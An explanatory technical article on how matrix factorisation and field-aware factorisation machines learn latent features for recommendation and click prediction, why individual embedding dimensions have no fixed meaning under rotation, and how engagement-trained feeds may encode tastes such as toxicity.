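# Latent features in factorisation-based recommender systems: why they resist interpretation and what they encode

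## How matrix factorisation learns latent features

A recommender system is software that chooses which films, songs, products or posts to show a person when the catalogue is too large to browse. Many of these systems rely largely on records of what people have already watched, bought or clicked. Matrix factorisation turns these records into predictions. It describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers, called an embedding or vector, and adjusts the numbers until they reproduce the records reasonably well. The numbers are values of quantities that researchers call latent features, or latent factors.

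Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, describe latent features as abstract quantities that people usually cannot interpret by inspection. Yet these features may encode a taste for humorous or toxic (roughly, abusive) content, as Kalra (2025) suggests in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, which reports an experiment on a large Indian social media platform.

### A table that is mostly empty

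Ratings can be arranged in a table with one row per user and one column per item, where each cell holds that user's rating of that item or is blank if there is none. The best-known table of this kind came from Netflix, then an online DVD rental company, which released it on 2 October 2006 (*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, 2012). The company offered a million dollars to the first team that could predict held-back ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own system. According to *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009), the data contained more than 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, by about 500,000 customers on more than 17,000 films. A table of that size has some 8.5 billion cells. *Extracting Features from Ratings* (Selke and Balke, 2011) puts the filled share at about 1.4 per cent.

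The system has to estimate the blanks in the ratings table and then recommend the items with the highest estimates. Older "neighbourhood" methods do this by finding people whose ratings resemble the user's and averaging their ratings for each item. Matrix factorisation instead assumes that a modest number of features accounts for most of the pattern in the table. It gives each user u a vector pᵤ and each item i a vector qᵢ of the same length. The predicted rating is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying them position by position and adding up the results.

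predicted rating = pᵤ · qᵢ = pᵤ₁qᵢ₁ + pᵤ₂qᵢ₂ + … + pᵤₖqᵢₖ

Each number in qᵢ measures how much of some feature the item has, and the matching number in pᵤ measures how strongly the user responds to that feature. Both can be negative, so an item with a negative score on a feature the user dislikes gets a higher predicted rating.

Matrix factorisation works because it uses far fewer numbers than the table has cells. With 50 numbers per vector, Netflix's roughly 517,000 users and films combined need about 26 million numbers, while the table has 8.5 billion cells. The model therefore cannot store each cell separately. It can only approximate the known ratings by using regularities that many users share, and it uses the same regularities to estimate the missing ratings.

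Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool in linear algebra for splitting a full table into a product of two thin ones, is undefined when cells are missing. Earlier systems filled the missing cells with estimates first, which took a lot of computation and could distort the data. The method that caught on during the Netflix contest fits only the ratings that exist. A competitor known as Simon Funk popularised it, and according to course notes from the University of Edinburgh, he beat Netflix's system early on with a short program in C. Funk explained the idea to Piatetsky-Shapiro in *Interview with Simon Funk* (2007). Multiplying a single column of numbers by a single row produces a whole table, and the method looks for the column and row that bring this table closest to the real one. Each such pair is one latent feature, and further pairs make up the rest of the vectors.

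### Bias terms

Much of the variation in ratings has nothing to do with a match between a person and a film. Some people are harsh, and some films please nearly everyone. Koren, Bell and Volinsky therefore take these effects out before the vectors do any work:

predicted rating = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ · qᵢ

Here μ is the average of all ratings, bᵤ is the user's bias (how far their ratings tend to be above or below the average) and bᵢ is the item's. They give the example of predicting how a critical viewer called Joe would rate *Titanic*. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to be rated 0.5 above average and Joe tends to rate films 0.3 below it, the first estimate is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. The dot product then models only what remains, which is Joe's particular liking or dislike for films of this sort.

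Separating the bias terms from the vectors affects what the vectors can be said to contain. Suppose nearly every user of a video app shares crude jokes at the same high rate. The item biases of those jokes can absorb the whole effect, so the vectors need not encode crudeness. The vectors have a pattern to capture only if some users share such jokes more than the bias terms predict and others share them less. In a model of this form, the vectors therefore describe differences in taste between users.

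### Training

To find good values, the system minimises a loss, a single number that measures how badly the current vectors fit. Koren and colleagues use the squared error over the known ratings plus a penalty:

loss = Σ [ (rᵤᵢ − μ − bᵤ − bᵢ − pᵤ · qᵢ)² + λ(‖pᵤ‖² + ‖qᵢ‖² + bᵤ² + bᵢ²) ]

The sum runs over the pairs for which a rating rᵤᵢ exists, and ‖pᵤ‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in pᵤ. The part multiplied by λ is L2 regularisation, which penalises large numbers. Without it, if a user has rated only three films, a model with fifty numbers for that user could reproduce the three ratings perfectly and predict a fourth absurdly. Designers usually set λ by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts ratings left out of training.

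There are two usual ways to minimise the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the one in Funk's program, goes through the ratings one at a time. For each it computes the error e, the observed value minus the prediction, and moves both vectors a little in the direction that reduces it:

new p = p + γ(e·q − λp)

new q = q + γ(e·p − λq)

The learning rate γ sets the size of the move. Bias terms get small corrections of the same kind.

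A single training step takes only simple arithmetic. In this example, a user has the vector p = (0.5, 0.2), an item has the vector q = (0.4, 0.6), and biases and regularisation are left out. The prediction is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.32. The user clicked, which the table records as 1, so the error is 0.68. With a learning rate of 0.1, the user's vector moves by 0.068 times the item's vector and becomes about (0.527, 0.241). The item's vector moves by 0.068 times the user's old vector and becomes about (0.434, 0.614). The new prediction is about 0.377. This is still far from 1, but a training run makes many millions of such corrections, and most of them adjust vectors that other corrections have just changed.

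The step also changes predictions for items the user has never seen. A second item at (0.3, 0.7) lies close to the one the user clicked, so its predicted score rises from 0.29 to about 0.327, even though there is no data on this user and that item. A third item at (0.6, −0.4) lies at right angles to the clicked one, so its score stays at 0.22. A click on one post therefore promotes other posts to the extent that their vectors point the same way as the clicked post's. The vectors align because similar people engaged with those posts in the past.

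The second method, alternating least squares, solves for one set of vectors at a time, because the problem has no direct solution when both sets are unknown. If the item vectors are held fixed, finding each user's vector is an ordinary regression problem, which a computer can solve exactly. The system solves for all the users this way, then holds their vectors fixed and solves for all the items, repeating both steps until the vectors settle. Gradient descent is generally simpler and faster, as Koren and colleagues note, but the alternating method is easy to spread over many machines and handles tables with no blanks better.

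No one names a feature in either procedure, and no part of the loss refers to concepts such as "comedy" or "violence". The designer decides how many features there will be, as Castells and Jannach point out, and the fitting determines what they are. Koren and colleagues describe 20 to 100 features as typical. On the Netflix data they used as many as 1,500, and accuracy kept improving as the number grew.

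The contest established the method's reputation. Netflix's own system had a root-mean-square error of 0.9514 stars, and the prize required 0.8563. By 2008, Koren's team had improved on Netflix's system by 9.46 per cent by blending more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from variants of factorisation. The eventual winner also relied on factor models, according to Selke and Balke.

### Dimensions and directions

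A dimension (or axis) is one position in the list, such as the third number of every vector. A direction is a weighted combination of dimensions. Much of the confusion about whether latent features "mean" anything comes from treating the two as the same.

Suppose two comedies have the vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and two dramas have (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Sorting the four films by either number, from highest to lowest, gives comedy, drama, comedy, drama, so neither dimension measures comedy on its own. But the two numbers add up to 1 for both comedies and 0 for both dramas, so the model does separate the genres, along a direction that matches neither axis.

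Training does not favour the axes over other directions, because rotating all the vectors together leaves every prediction unchanged. Bias terms aside, the items ranked highest for a user are those whose vectors extend furthest in the direction of the user's vector. A system could therefore recommend more and more comedy to a user without any single number in its vectors representing comedy. Evidence that no individual dimension is readable does not count against the claim that the vectors encode humour.

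### From ratings to engagement

Few people rate what they watch, so recommender systems have much more implicit feedback, such as clicks, purchases, shares and viewing time, than ratings. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes how these data differ from ratings and adapts matrix factorisation to them. The paper uses four weeks of data from about 300,000 television set-top boxes, covering some 17,000 programmes.

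The main difficulty is that implicit data contain no dislikes. A viewer who did not watch a programme may have hated the idea of it, or may never have heard of it. Training only on what people watched would teach the model that everyone likes everything. Their solution splits each record in two. The preference zᵤᵢ is 1 if the user watched any of the programme and 0 otherwise. The confidence cᵤᵢ expresses how far to trust that value, and in its simplest form it is 1 + αrᵤᵢ, where rᵤᵢ is the amount watched, measured in whole showings. With α = 40, a setting that worked well for them, a programme watched once in full has a confidence of 41 and an unwatched one a confidence of 1. The loss now covers every pair of user and item:

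loss = Σ cᵤᵢ(zᵤᵢ − pᵤ · qᵢ)² + λ(Σ‖pᵤ‖² + Σ‖qᵢ‖²)

That can mean billions of terms, too many to visit one by one, so Hu and colleagues turned to alternating least squares. With the item vectors stacked in a matrix Q, one user's confidences along the diagonal of a matrix C and that user's preferences in a list z, the best vector for the user is

pᵤ = (QᵀCQ + λI)⁻¹QᵀCz

where I is the identity matrix. The expensive part is QᵀCQ, and it equals QᵀQ + Qᵀ(C − I)Q. The first piece is the same for every user, so the computer works it out once. The second involves only the programmes this user watched, because C − I is zero everywhere else. The cost of training then grows in proportion to the number of recorded events, however many blanks surround them.

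To test the model, Hu and colleagues ranked all programmes for each user, leaving out those the user had already watched, and checked how far down the list the programmes watched the following week appeared. Random order would put them at 50 per cent on average. Ranking by popularity put them at 16.46 per cent, a neighbourhood method at 10.74, and the factor model with 100 dimensions at 8.56. The model did worse, at 13.40, when it treated raw viewing amounts as ratings. *Does Weighting Improve Matrix Factorization for Recommender Systems?* (Ayoub, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) qualifies the lesson about confidence. It compared many weighting schemes and found that large models often do as well or better without any weights, and that weights help mainly when the model is small.

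Viewing time is a rough guide to liking. For example, a television left on after a programme keeps recording views while its owner sleeps. Hu and colleagues corrected for this by cutting the weight of the third programme after a channel change by half and that of the fifth by 99 per cent. They had to make this correction themselves because the model would have fitted those views as readily as any others.

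### What "maximising engagement" means

The goal of predicting exact ratings has also lost ground. What a service needs is a good order for the top of a list, and some systems now train for order directly. Bayesian Personalised Ranking, which Castells and Jannach treat as the representative method, takes an item i that the user engaged with and an item j that the user did not, and sets the probability that i belongs above j at

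1 / (1 + exp(−(pᵤ · qᵢ − pᵤ · qⱼ)))

Training then raises that probability over many such pairs. For a single user, μ and bᵤ add the same amount to every item's score, so the order of the list depends only on each item's bias and the match between the user and item vectors.

The phrase "maximising engagement", often used to describe such systems, covers two separate operations. In training, the model learns to predict engagement from past records with as little error as possible. In serving, the feed sorts the available items by predicted engagement and shows the top of the list, and this sorting creates the push towards more engagement.

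The social network X, for example, published the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). According to the description accompanying the May 2026 release (X, 2026), a model predicts the probability that a user will take each of about fifteen actions, including liking, replying to or sharing a post, lingering on it, blocking its author and reporting it. The feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. The company's engineers therefore define "engagement" when they choose the weights.

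Users do not have to approve of what they engage with, and an angry reply still counts as a reply. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports a study which found that X's feed treats outrage as interest. A model fitted to engagement is likely to learn what makes people respond, but the records it learns from do not mark which responses people would endorse on reflection.

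### Learned vectors in the recommenders of 2025 and 2026

Ayoub and colleagues, some of them at Netflix, say that plain matrix factorisation is still widely used and that a carefully tuned version can match or beat neural networks on certain benchmarks. It is also a standard baseline for new methods. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), for example, compares its method with a ten-dimensional factorisation that includes bias terms. But factorisation does not always perform well. *Yambda-5B* (2025) introduces a very large music dataset and tests several methods on a version called Yambda-50M. On a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, the implicit-feedback method of Hu and colleagues scored 0.041, while a simple item-neighbour method scored 0.078.

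Matrix factorisation's larger legacy is the dot product between learned vectors. Big services usually recommend in two stages: a fast search retrieves perhaps a thousand candidates from millions of items, then a slower model ranks them. For the first stage, many use a two-tower model, in which one neural network turns data about the user into a vector and another does the same for the item. The score is the dot product of the two vectors, or a close relative of it. Meta (2023) described such a model for Instagram's Explore page, trained to predict engagement events such as likes. X's feed uses the same method to retrieve posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The towers can also be language models, as in *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026). Services favour this design because it is fast. They can compute every item's vector in advance, so when a user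 opens the app they only need to compute one new vector and search for the items that best match it.

Some of these models still learn a separate vector for each item, much as Funk's program did. In *Orthogonal Norm Growth in Two-Tower Retrieval*, Atamaniuk (2026) proves that, under narrow conditions, every update that moves an item's vector also lengthens it. The conditions are that the loss depends only on angles, each item has its own parameters, and training uses plain gradient descent or a close variant, without common refinements such as momentum. With a dot-product loss or the widely used Adam optimiser, the proof no longer holds, though vectors may still lengthen. Popular items get more updates, so where the effect occurs their vectors can end up longer, and a dot product depends on vector length as well as angle. In one experiment on Amazon book ratings, with a model the proof doesn't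 cover, scoring by the raw dot product instead of the angle alone increased the most popular 1 per cent of items' share of users' top-100 lists by about 20 percentage points. On film ratings, the difference was under two points. If a model has no bias term to account for popularity, its vectors can therefore encode some popularity as well as taste.

The dot product combines user and item only after each has been reduced to a single vector, and *A Learnable Fully Interacted Two-Tower Model for Pre-Ranking System* (2025) argues that this limits what the model can express. Ding and Zhai (2024) report in *Retrieval with Learned Similarities* that the most advanced retrieval systems have moved to more elaborate scoring functions. Other designs keep the dot product but enrich the vectors. Field-aware models, for example, give each input several vectors instead of one. Ranking models can depart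 further from the dot product. X's ranker is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and it processes the user's engagement history together with the candidate post. X states that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. Such a ranker still learns from engagement, and its internal features are still unlabelled, but its score is no longer a simple product of one user vector and one item vector. Findings about factorisation apply fairly directly to the retrieval stage of a modern feed, but for the ranking stage they are at best a guide to what a model can learn from the training data.

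## How field-aware factorisation machines learn several vectors per feature

Matrix factorisation uses only the user's identity and the item shown in each event. A service usually has more data, such as the website, the advertiser, the hour, the type of phone and sometimes the user's gender. Field-aware factorisation machines (FFMs) extend the dot product to all of these. *Field-aware Factorization Machines for CTR Prediction* (Juan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2016) established the method for predicting clicks on advertisements. Platforms have also used it for feeds, including the Indian platform in Kalra's experiment.

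Papers on these models call ESPN or "male" a feature. This section calls them inputs because, unlike latent features, they are known facts with names. A field is a group of inputs of one kind. For example, ESPN, Vogue and NBC belong to the field Publisher, and Nike, Gucci and Adidas belong to Advertiser. Each time a site displays an ad, one input per field is usually present. In the formulas below, xᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent.

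### Poly2: one weight for every pair

The simplest click model gives each input one weight and adds up the weights of the inputs present. Juan and colleagues show where this fails with invented data, in which the share of displays that users clicked depends on the combination of site and brand:

| | Nike | Gucci |
|---|---|---|
| ESPN | 80% | 10% |
| Vogue | 15% | 90% |

With one weight per input, the difference between Nike's and Gucci's scores is Nike's weight minus Gucci's, which is the same on every site. The model therefore cannot score Nike higher than Gucci on ESPN and lower on Vogue.

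Poly2, short for degree-2 polynomial mapping, solves this by learning a separate weight θᵢⱼ for every pair of inputs:

score = Σ θᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ, summed over all pairs i < j

This formula leaves out the single-input weights and the overall constant, which real systems normally add back. The weight for ESPN and Nike can now be high regardless of what happens on Vogue. But n inputs make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and most of those pairs never occur. In *Training and Testing Low-degree Polynomial Data Mappings via Linear SVM*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2010) applied a model of this kind to a language-processing task with 46,155 inputs, which make about a billion possible pairs. Only about 1.4 million weights ended up nonzero.

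Poly2 learns nothing about a pair missing from its training data. In Criteo AI Lab's version of the example, no Gucci ad has ever run on ESPN, so Poly2 has no data for the ESPN–Gucci weight and makes only a trivial prediction for that pair. Poly2 also handles rare pairs poorly. If ESPN has shown a single Adidas ad and nobody clicked, Poly2 may learn a strongly negative weight from that one display.

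### Factorisation machines: one vector for every input

Rendle (2010), in *Factorization Machines*, replaced the separate pair weights with dot products. In a factorisation machine (FM), each input i has one vector vᵢ of k numbers:

score = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ) xᵢxⱼ

The last sum again runs over all pairs. If the only inputs are a user and an item, the formula reduces to w₀ + wᵤ + wᵢ + vᵤ · vᵢ, which is matrix factorisation with bias terms.

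Because every pair involving ESPN uses the same ESPN vector, data on one pair affects the predictions for others. In the smallest case, k = 1 and each vector is a single number. Suppose the model is trained on every combination in the table above except ESPN–Gucci, and converts a score s into a click probability using 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The values ESPN = 1, Nike = 1.39, Vogue = −1.25 and Gucci = −1.76 reproduce the three known rates of 80, 15 and 90 per cent. They also give the missing pair a score of 1 × (−1.76) = −1.76, or a click rate of about 15 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the full table. With longer vectors, the three known rates would not determine the fourth, which would also depend on regularisation and on what the model had learned from other sites and brands.

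FMs are also fast. Scoring every pair separately would take time proportional to the square of the number of inputs present, but Rendle showed that the pair terms add up to

½ ( ‖Σ vᵢ‖² − Σ ‖vᵢ‖² )

where both sums cover only the inputs present. Squaring the sum of the vectors produces every pair twice, plus each vector multiplied by itself. Subtracting the self-products and halving leaves each pair once. The shortcut works only because an input brings the same vector to every pair.

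### FFMs: one vector for every field an input may meet

Criteo AI Lab's example then adds the user's gender. For a man who sees a Nike ad on ESPN, the pair terms of an FM are

v(ESPN) · v(Nike) + v(ESPN) · v(Male) + v(Nike) · v(Male)

Here, the vector for ESPN must capture both which brands do well on ESPN and how men and women differ in clicking on the site. Those patterns may have little to do with each other, and a short vector that has to fit both may fit neither well.

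An FFM gives ESPN one vector for use with advertisers and another for use with genders. With P, A and G for the three fields, the score is

w(ESPN, A) · w(Nike, P) + w(ESPN, G) · w(Male, P) + w(Nike, G) · w(Male, A)

In the first term, ESPN uses its advertiser vector because Nike is an advertiser, and Nike uses its publisher vector because ESPN is a publisher. The second term pairs ESPN's gender vector with the publisher vector of "male", and the third pairs Nike's gender vector with the advertiser vector of "male". In general, if input i belongs to field a and input j to field b,

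score = Σ ( w(i,b) · w(j,a) ) xᵢxⱼ

The idea grew out of a model for recommending tags, which factorised user–item, user–tag and item–tag pairs in separate spaces. A team in the 2012 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, extended the model to more fields, and Juan and colleagues named the result the field-aware factorisation machine.

Designers choose the fields. This is easy for categories such as publisher and advertiser but awkward for quantities such as age or price, which designers usually divide into bands first. If every feature belongs to the same field, as with the words of a sentence, the FFM is equivalent to an ordinary FM.

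Extra vectors require more memory and time. The table below compares the models for n inputs, F fields and k dimensions, excluding single-input weights. The example has a million inputs and 39 fields, the same number of fields as a well-known Criteo data set.

| Model | Learned numbers | In the example | Work per score grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poly2 | n(n − 1)/2 | about 500 billion | F² |
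| FM | nk | 40 million (k = 40) | Fk |
| FFM | nFk | 156 million (k = 4) | F²k |

Programmers shrink Poly2 by hashing feature pairs into a fixed number of slots, where pairs in the same slot share a weight. FFMs need far fewer dimensions per vector (k) than FMs because each vector only has to model interactions with features from one field. But FFMs can't use Rendle's shortcut, which computes an FM's pairwise interactions without a separate dot product for each pair, so one prediction with 39 fields takes 741 dot products.

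### Training, and when to stop

An FFM for clicks learns by minimising the logistic loss. With y = 1 for a click and y = −1 for no click, the total is

loss = (λ/2)‖w‖² + Σ log(1 + exp(−y · score))

where the sum runs over all recorded displays. A score of 2 costs 0.13 if the user clicked and 2.13 if the user did not, so confident mistakes are expensive.

Training goes through the displays one at a time, much as Funk's program went through ratings. For each it computes

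κ = −y / (1 + exp(y · score))

which is close to zero when the model was confidently right and close to 1 in size when it was confidently wrong. For every pair of inputs present, the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) is

for w(i,b): g = λw(i,b) + κw(j,a)

for w(j,a): g = λw(j,a) + κw(i,b)

The update then moves each vector against the gradient. After a click, κ is negative, so each vector moves roughly in the direction of its partner. After a display without a click, it moves roughly in the opposite direction. All the pairs in a display share the same κ, so a man's click on a Nike ad on ESPN strengthens ESPN–Nike, ESPN–male and Nike–male together, regardless of which pairs influenced the click. The model can separate their effects only by training on many displays with other combinations.

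The size of each step comes from AdaGrad, a method that keeps a running total G of squared gradients for every single number in the model:

G ← G + g²

w ← w − (η/√G) g

All the numbers share the learning rate η, but those that have already changed a lot get smaller updates. The vectors for an advertiser that appears in every second display therefore soon stabilise, while those for an advertiser that appears once a day still change noticeably each time it appears.

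FFMs overfit easily, fitting noise in the training data. In experiments by Juan and colleagues, strong regularisation (a large λ) kept the model from performing well. Weak regularisation gave better results at first, but with more passes through the data, the loss on new displays rose while the training loss kept falling. The linear model and Poly2 were much less sensitive to the number of passes.

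Their remedy was early stopping. They held out part of the data, measured the loss on it after each pass, and noted the pass after which the loss began to rise. Then they trained a fresh model on all the data for that number of passes, nine on one large data set and four on another. The method is not fully reliable, because the best number of passes for the held-out data may not be the best for future data. The vectors in a finished FFM therefore depend on when training stopped, and would have kept changing if it had continued.

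### Results on benchmarks and in advertising

Juan and colleagues had used FFMs to win two public click-prediction contests, one run by Criteo and the other by the advertising firm Avazu. For the paper, they compared simplified versions of their entries with the older models, running every model in their own software. The figures below show average logistic loss per display on the contests' hidden test data, where lower is better, and training time in seconds.

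| Model | Criteo loss | Time | Avazu loss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.46224 | 527 | 0.38833 | 164 |
| Poly2 | 0.44956 | 12,064 | 0.38347 | 911 |
| FM, k = 40 | 0.44922 | 2,022 | 0.38407 | 574 |
| FM, k = 100 | 0.44847 | 4,020 | 0.38531 | 1,277 |
| FFM, k = 4 | 0.44603 | 6,587 | 0.38223 | 340 |

Most of the improvement over the linear model comes from modelling feature pairs at all. On the Criteo data, the 40-dimensional FM lowers the loss by 0.013, and the FFM lowers it by another 0.003. Small differences mattered in these contests, and that further 0.003 would have moved an entry from 14th place to third.

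The advantage of FFMs depended on the kind of data. They did clearly better on two further data sets that were mostly categorical and sparse, meaning that each record contained few of the possible inputs. On a small data set about phishing websites, the plain FM had the lower loss, 0.092 against 0.107. On census data, no model of feature pairs improved much on the linear model. Records of who clicked what on which site are sparse and categorical, so they suit FFMs.

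Winning a contest does not prove that a method will work in production, and Netflix never deployed the winning entry of its own contest. Juan, Lefortier and Chapelle (2017), in *Field-aware Factorization Machines in a Real-world Online Advertising System*, tested FFMs in Criteo's live bidding system. The existing model was logistic regression with pair weights, essentially Poly2 with hashing. An FFM with the same number of hash slots would have needed more than 100 times the memory, so they cut the slots until the two models were equal in size. They also reduced k from 4 to 2, which hardly affected accuracy and kept prediction time to about twice that of the old model.

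The live test covered about five billion ad displays, split evenly between the two models. Advertisers' return on their spending rose by 0.97 per cent overall and by 2.61 per cent for small advertisers (fewer than 30 sales a day). Users clicked less but bought more. Juan, Lefortier and Chapelle attribute the larger gain for small advertisers to unseen feature pairs. Because small advertisers have less data for learning a separate weight for each pair, they benefit more from vectors learned from other pairs. The results fit this explanation, which is also the ESPN–Gucci argument, but the test did not isolate the cause.

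Criteo regularly retrains its models on data that largely overlap with the previous batch. In a simulation on the public Criteo data, starting each round from the last finished model to save time made predictions progressively worse, because the model overfitted the old data more each time. Starting instead from the model saved one pass before training finished solved the problem. It also allowed a much smaller window of training data, and the total time for the simulation fell from 20.6 hours to 0.9.

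### Deep FFMs and lighter successors

Outbrain, a company that recommends articles and ads on news sites, combined the FFM with a neural network. *A Bag of Tricks for Scaling CPU-based Deep FFMs* (Škrlj, Ben-Shalom and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which made more than 300 million predictions per second on ordinary processors, not graphics chips. The system passes the pair products and the output of a linear model to a small neural network, which computes the prediction, instead of adding the products into one score. A high product for one pair can therefore raise the score in some contexts and lower it in others.

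The accuracy measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen clicked display scores higher than a randomly chosen unclicked one. On the Avazu test data, the deep FFM reached 0.792, against 0.769 for the plain FFM and 0.776 for DCNv2, a neural network that multiplies its inputs together in successive layers. On the Criteo data, DCNv2 scored highest at 0.809, while the deep FFM scored 0.780, below even a carefully tuned linear model at 0.792.

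Two of the same engineers, by then at the advertising company Teads, report with colleagues in *DCN2* (Škrlj, Mramor et al., 2025) that their live system has moved to an improved version of DCNv2 and makes over half a billion predictions per second. They call it "in practice infeasible" to run a full FFM next to the network's own layers, and they kept a simpler layer that gives each input one vector and multiplies the dot product of each pair by a learned weight. The new system raised revenue per thousand displays by 3.2 per cent in live tests of click prediction. Changes other than this layer probably account for most of that gain, since a variant labelled "similarity kernel-only" only matched DCNv2 on the Criteo benchmark.

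The simpler layer resembles the field-weighted factorisation machine, which scores a pair as

R(a,b) × (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where R(a,b) is one learned number for the strength of the link between fields a and b. This adds only F(F − 1)/2 numbers to an ordinary FM. Shtoff, Viderman and colleagues (2024), in *Low Rank Field-Weighted Factorization Machines for Low Latency Item Recommendation*, made it faster by approximating the table of strengths, and put the result into a large online advertising system. *FM2* (2021) takes a middle course and learns a whole matrix for each pair of fields, which converts one input's vector before the dot product. Work on the family continues: Mazzetto, Khalili and colleagues (2026), in *tensorFM*, extend the field-weighted model from pairs to larger combinations of inputs.

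Plain FFMs are no longer the usual choice for large ranking systems. *Context Features Are Cheap* (Tkach, 2026), a paper from the advertising company Taboola, describes the dominant industrial template as one that computes FM-style dot products between fields and feeds them to a neural network. It mentions FFMs only as a variant to which the same speed-ups apply. In the template, each field has one vector that is used with every other field, so the FFM's separate vectors are largely gone.

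### No single vector for a user or an item

Having several vectors per feature affects how a model can be interpreted. In matrix factorisation, a film has one vector, so a reader can ask what its third number measures, although it usually measures nothing a person can name. In an FFM, the reader also has to specify the field, because ESPN has one vector for use with advertisers and another for use with genders, each with its own third number.

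Criteo AI Lab describes the FFM as splitting one latent space into several smaller ones. The example has three, which pair publisher with advertiser, publisher with gender, and advertiser with gender. The model multiplies the third number of w(ESPN, A) only by the third number of an advertiser's publisher vector, never by anything in the gender spaces, so no term in the score gives the third numbers of ESPN's two vectors a common meaning. With 39 fields there are 741 spaces, each with its own third dimension. Field-weighted models avoid this difficulty because each input has one vector again, though a negative strength R(a,b) can reverse a dimension's effect from one field to the next.

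Suppose a video app trains an FFM on users, posts, age groups and languages, and a researcher wants to know whether it has learned a taste for crude jokes. The researcher might start with the user–post space, because each user and each post has a single vector there, as in matrix factorisation. But if younger people share such jokes more than older people do, the space for age groups and posts can account for that difference. The user–post vectors then need to encode only the variation among people of the same age, so searching only those vectors could miss much of what the model has learned. The researcher could instead join all of a post's vectors into one long list and look for crudeness there. That would show whether the information is present, but the researcher would still have to check each field pair to find out which users it affects.

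## Theory: why a single dimension has no fixed meaning

Even in plain matrix factorisation, no single number in a vector has a fixed meaning, because many different sets of vectors produce exactly the same predictions.

### Different vectors, same predictions

Stack the user vectors as the rows of a matrix A and the item vectors as the columns of a matrix B. The table of all dot products is then AB. Take any invertible matrix M, meaning one whose effect another matrix, M⁻¹, can undo, and replace A with AM and B with M⁻¹B. The new table is

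(AM)(M⁻¹B) = A(MM⁻¹)B = AB

The matrix M can stretch, slant or rotate the vectors, but every prediction stays the same, so the model fits the known ratings exactly as well as before. Selke and Balke conclude that the direction of the axes is "completely arbitrary" and call labelling them "a hopeless undertaking".

L2 regularisation removes some of this freedom. Suppose M multiplies the first number of every user by t and divides the first number of every item by t. If the squares of those numbers originally summed to a for users and b for items, their share of the penalty changes from a + b to t²a + b/t². Only one amount of stretching minimises this sum, and a fully trained model is already at that minimum, so any further stretching raises the loss.

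Rotations escape the penalty because they do not change the length of any vector. For a rotation, M⁻¹ is the transpose Mᵀ, so the squared length of a user's vector p (written as a row) becomes

(pM)(pM)ᵀ = pMMᵀpᵀ = ppᵀ

The same holds for items, and also for reflections, which this section counts as rotations. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) points out that with an L2 penalty, the best solution is unique only up to rotation. Selke and Balke's statement that regularisation usually guarantees a unique best solution in theory is therefore too strong for this penalty. A rotation in k dimensions has k(k − 1)/2 angles, so a model with 50 numbers per vector leaves 1,225 angles undetermined.

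### Kalra's example, turned by 45 degrees

In an appendix, Kalra illustrates matrix factorisation with three users and two films. User 1 rates the films 1 and 0, user 2 rates them 0 and 2, and user 3 rates them 3 and 0. Kalra factorises this table by singular value decomposition and suggests that the first dimension "could represent the toxicity" of a film and the second could represent comedy. On that reading, users 1 and 3 prefer toxic films and user 2 prefers comedy.

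The labels are an assumption made to explain the method. The table records who rated what and contains no information about what the films are like. The original vectors below include the singular values on the users' side, and the second column shows the same five vectors rotated 45 degrees clockwise.

| | Original vector | Rotated vector |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| User 2 | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) |
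| User 3 | (3, 0) | (2.12, −2.12) |
| Film 1 ("toxic") | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Film 2 ("comedy") | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |

With the rotated vectors, user 3's predicted ratings are still 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 for film 1 and 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 for film 2. The other four predictions are also unchanged. But the two films now have the same first number, so the first dimension cannot measure toxicity. The second number is positive for the comedy and negative for the toxic film, so the second dimension measures a contrast between the two.

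Someone who saw only the rotated version might call the first dimension "gives high ratings" and the second "comedy rather than toxicity". Those names would fit the numbers as well as Kalra's do, and nobody could tell from the ratings which pair is right. But the direction (0.71, −0.71) in the rotated version still separates the toxic film from the comedy, exactly as (1, 0) does in the original.

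### One rotation in a factorisation machine, 45 in an FFM

The same algebra extends to the models that advertisers use. In a factorisation machine, each input has one vector for all its partners. Suppose the inputs of each field are multiplied by a matrix of their own: Mₚ for publishers, Mₐ for advertisers and M₉ for genders. If the vectors in each field spread across all k dimensions, the dot products between fields survive only if

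MₚᵀMₐ = I, MₚᵀM₉ = I and MₐᵀM₉ = I

The first two conditions make Mₐ and M₉ equal. The third then becomes MₐᵀMₐ = I, which is the definition of a rotation, and Mₚ has to be the same rotation. So all the vectors in a factorisation machine with three or more fields must share a single rotation, even without regularisation. Matrix factorisation has only users and items, so it allows a wider range of transformations.

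In an FFM, the vectors that publishers use with advertisers meet only the vectors that advertisers use with publishers. Rotating these two sets together by a matrix M gives

(M w(i,b)) · (M w(j,a)) = w(i,b)ᵀMᵀM w(j,a) = w(i,b) · w(j,a)

No other term in the score contains either set, and the L2 penalty depends only on the vectors' lengths. Each pair of different fields therefore has its own rotation, independent of the others, which training does not determine. With ten fields, such a model has 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs and therefore 45 free rotations, while a factorisation machine has one.

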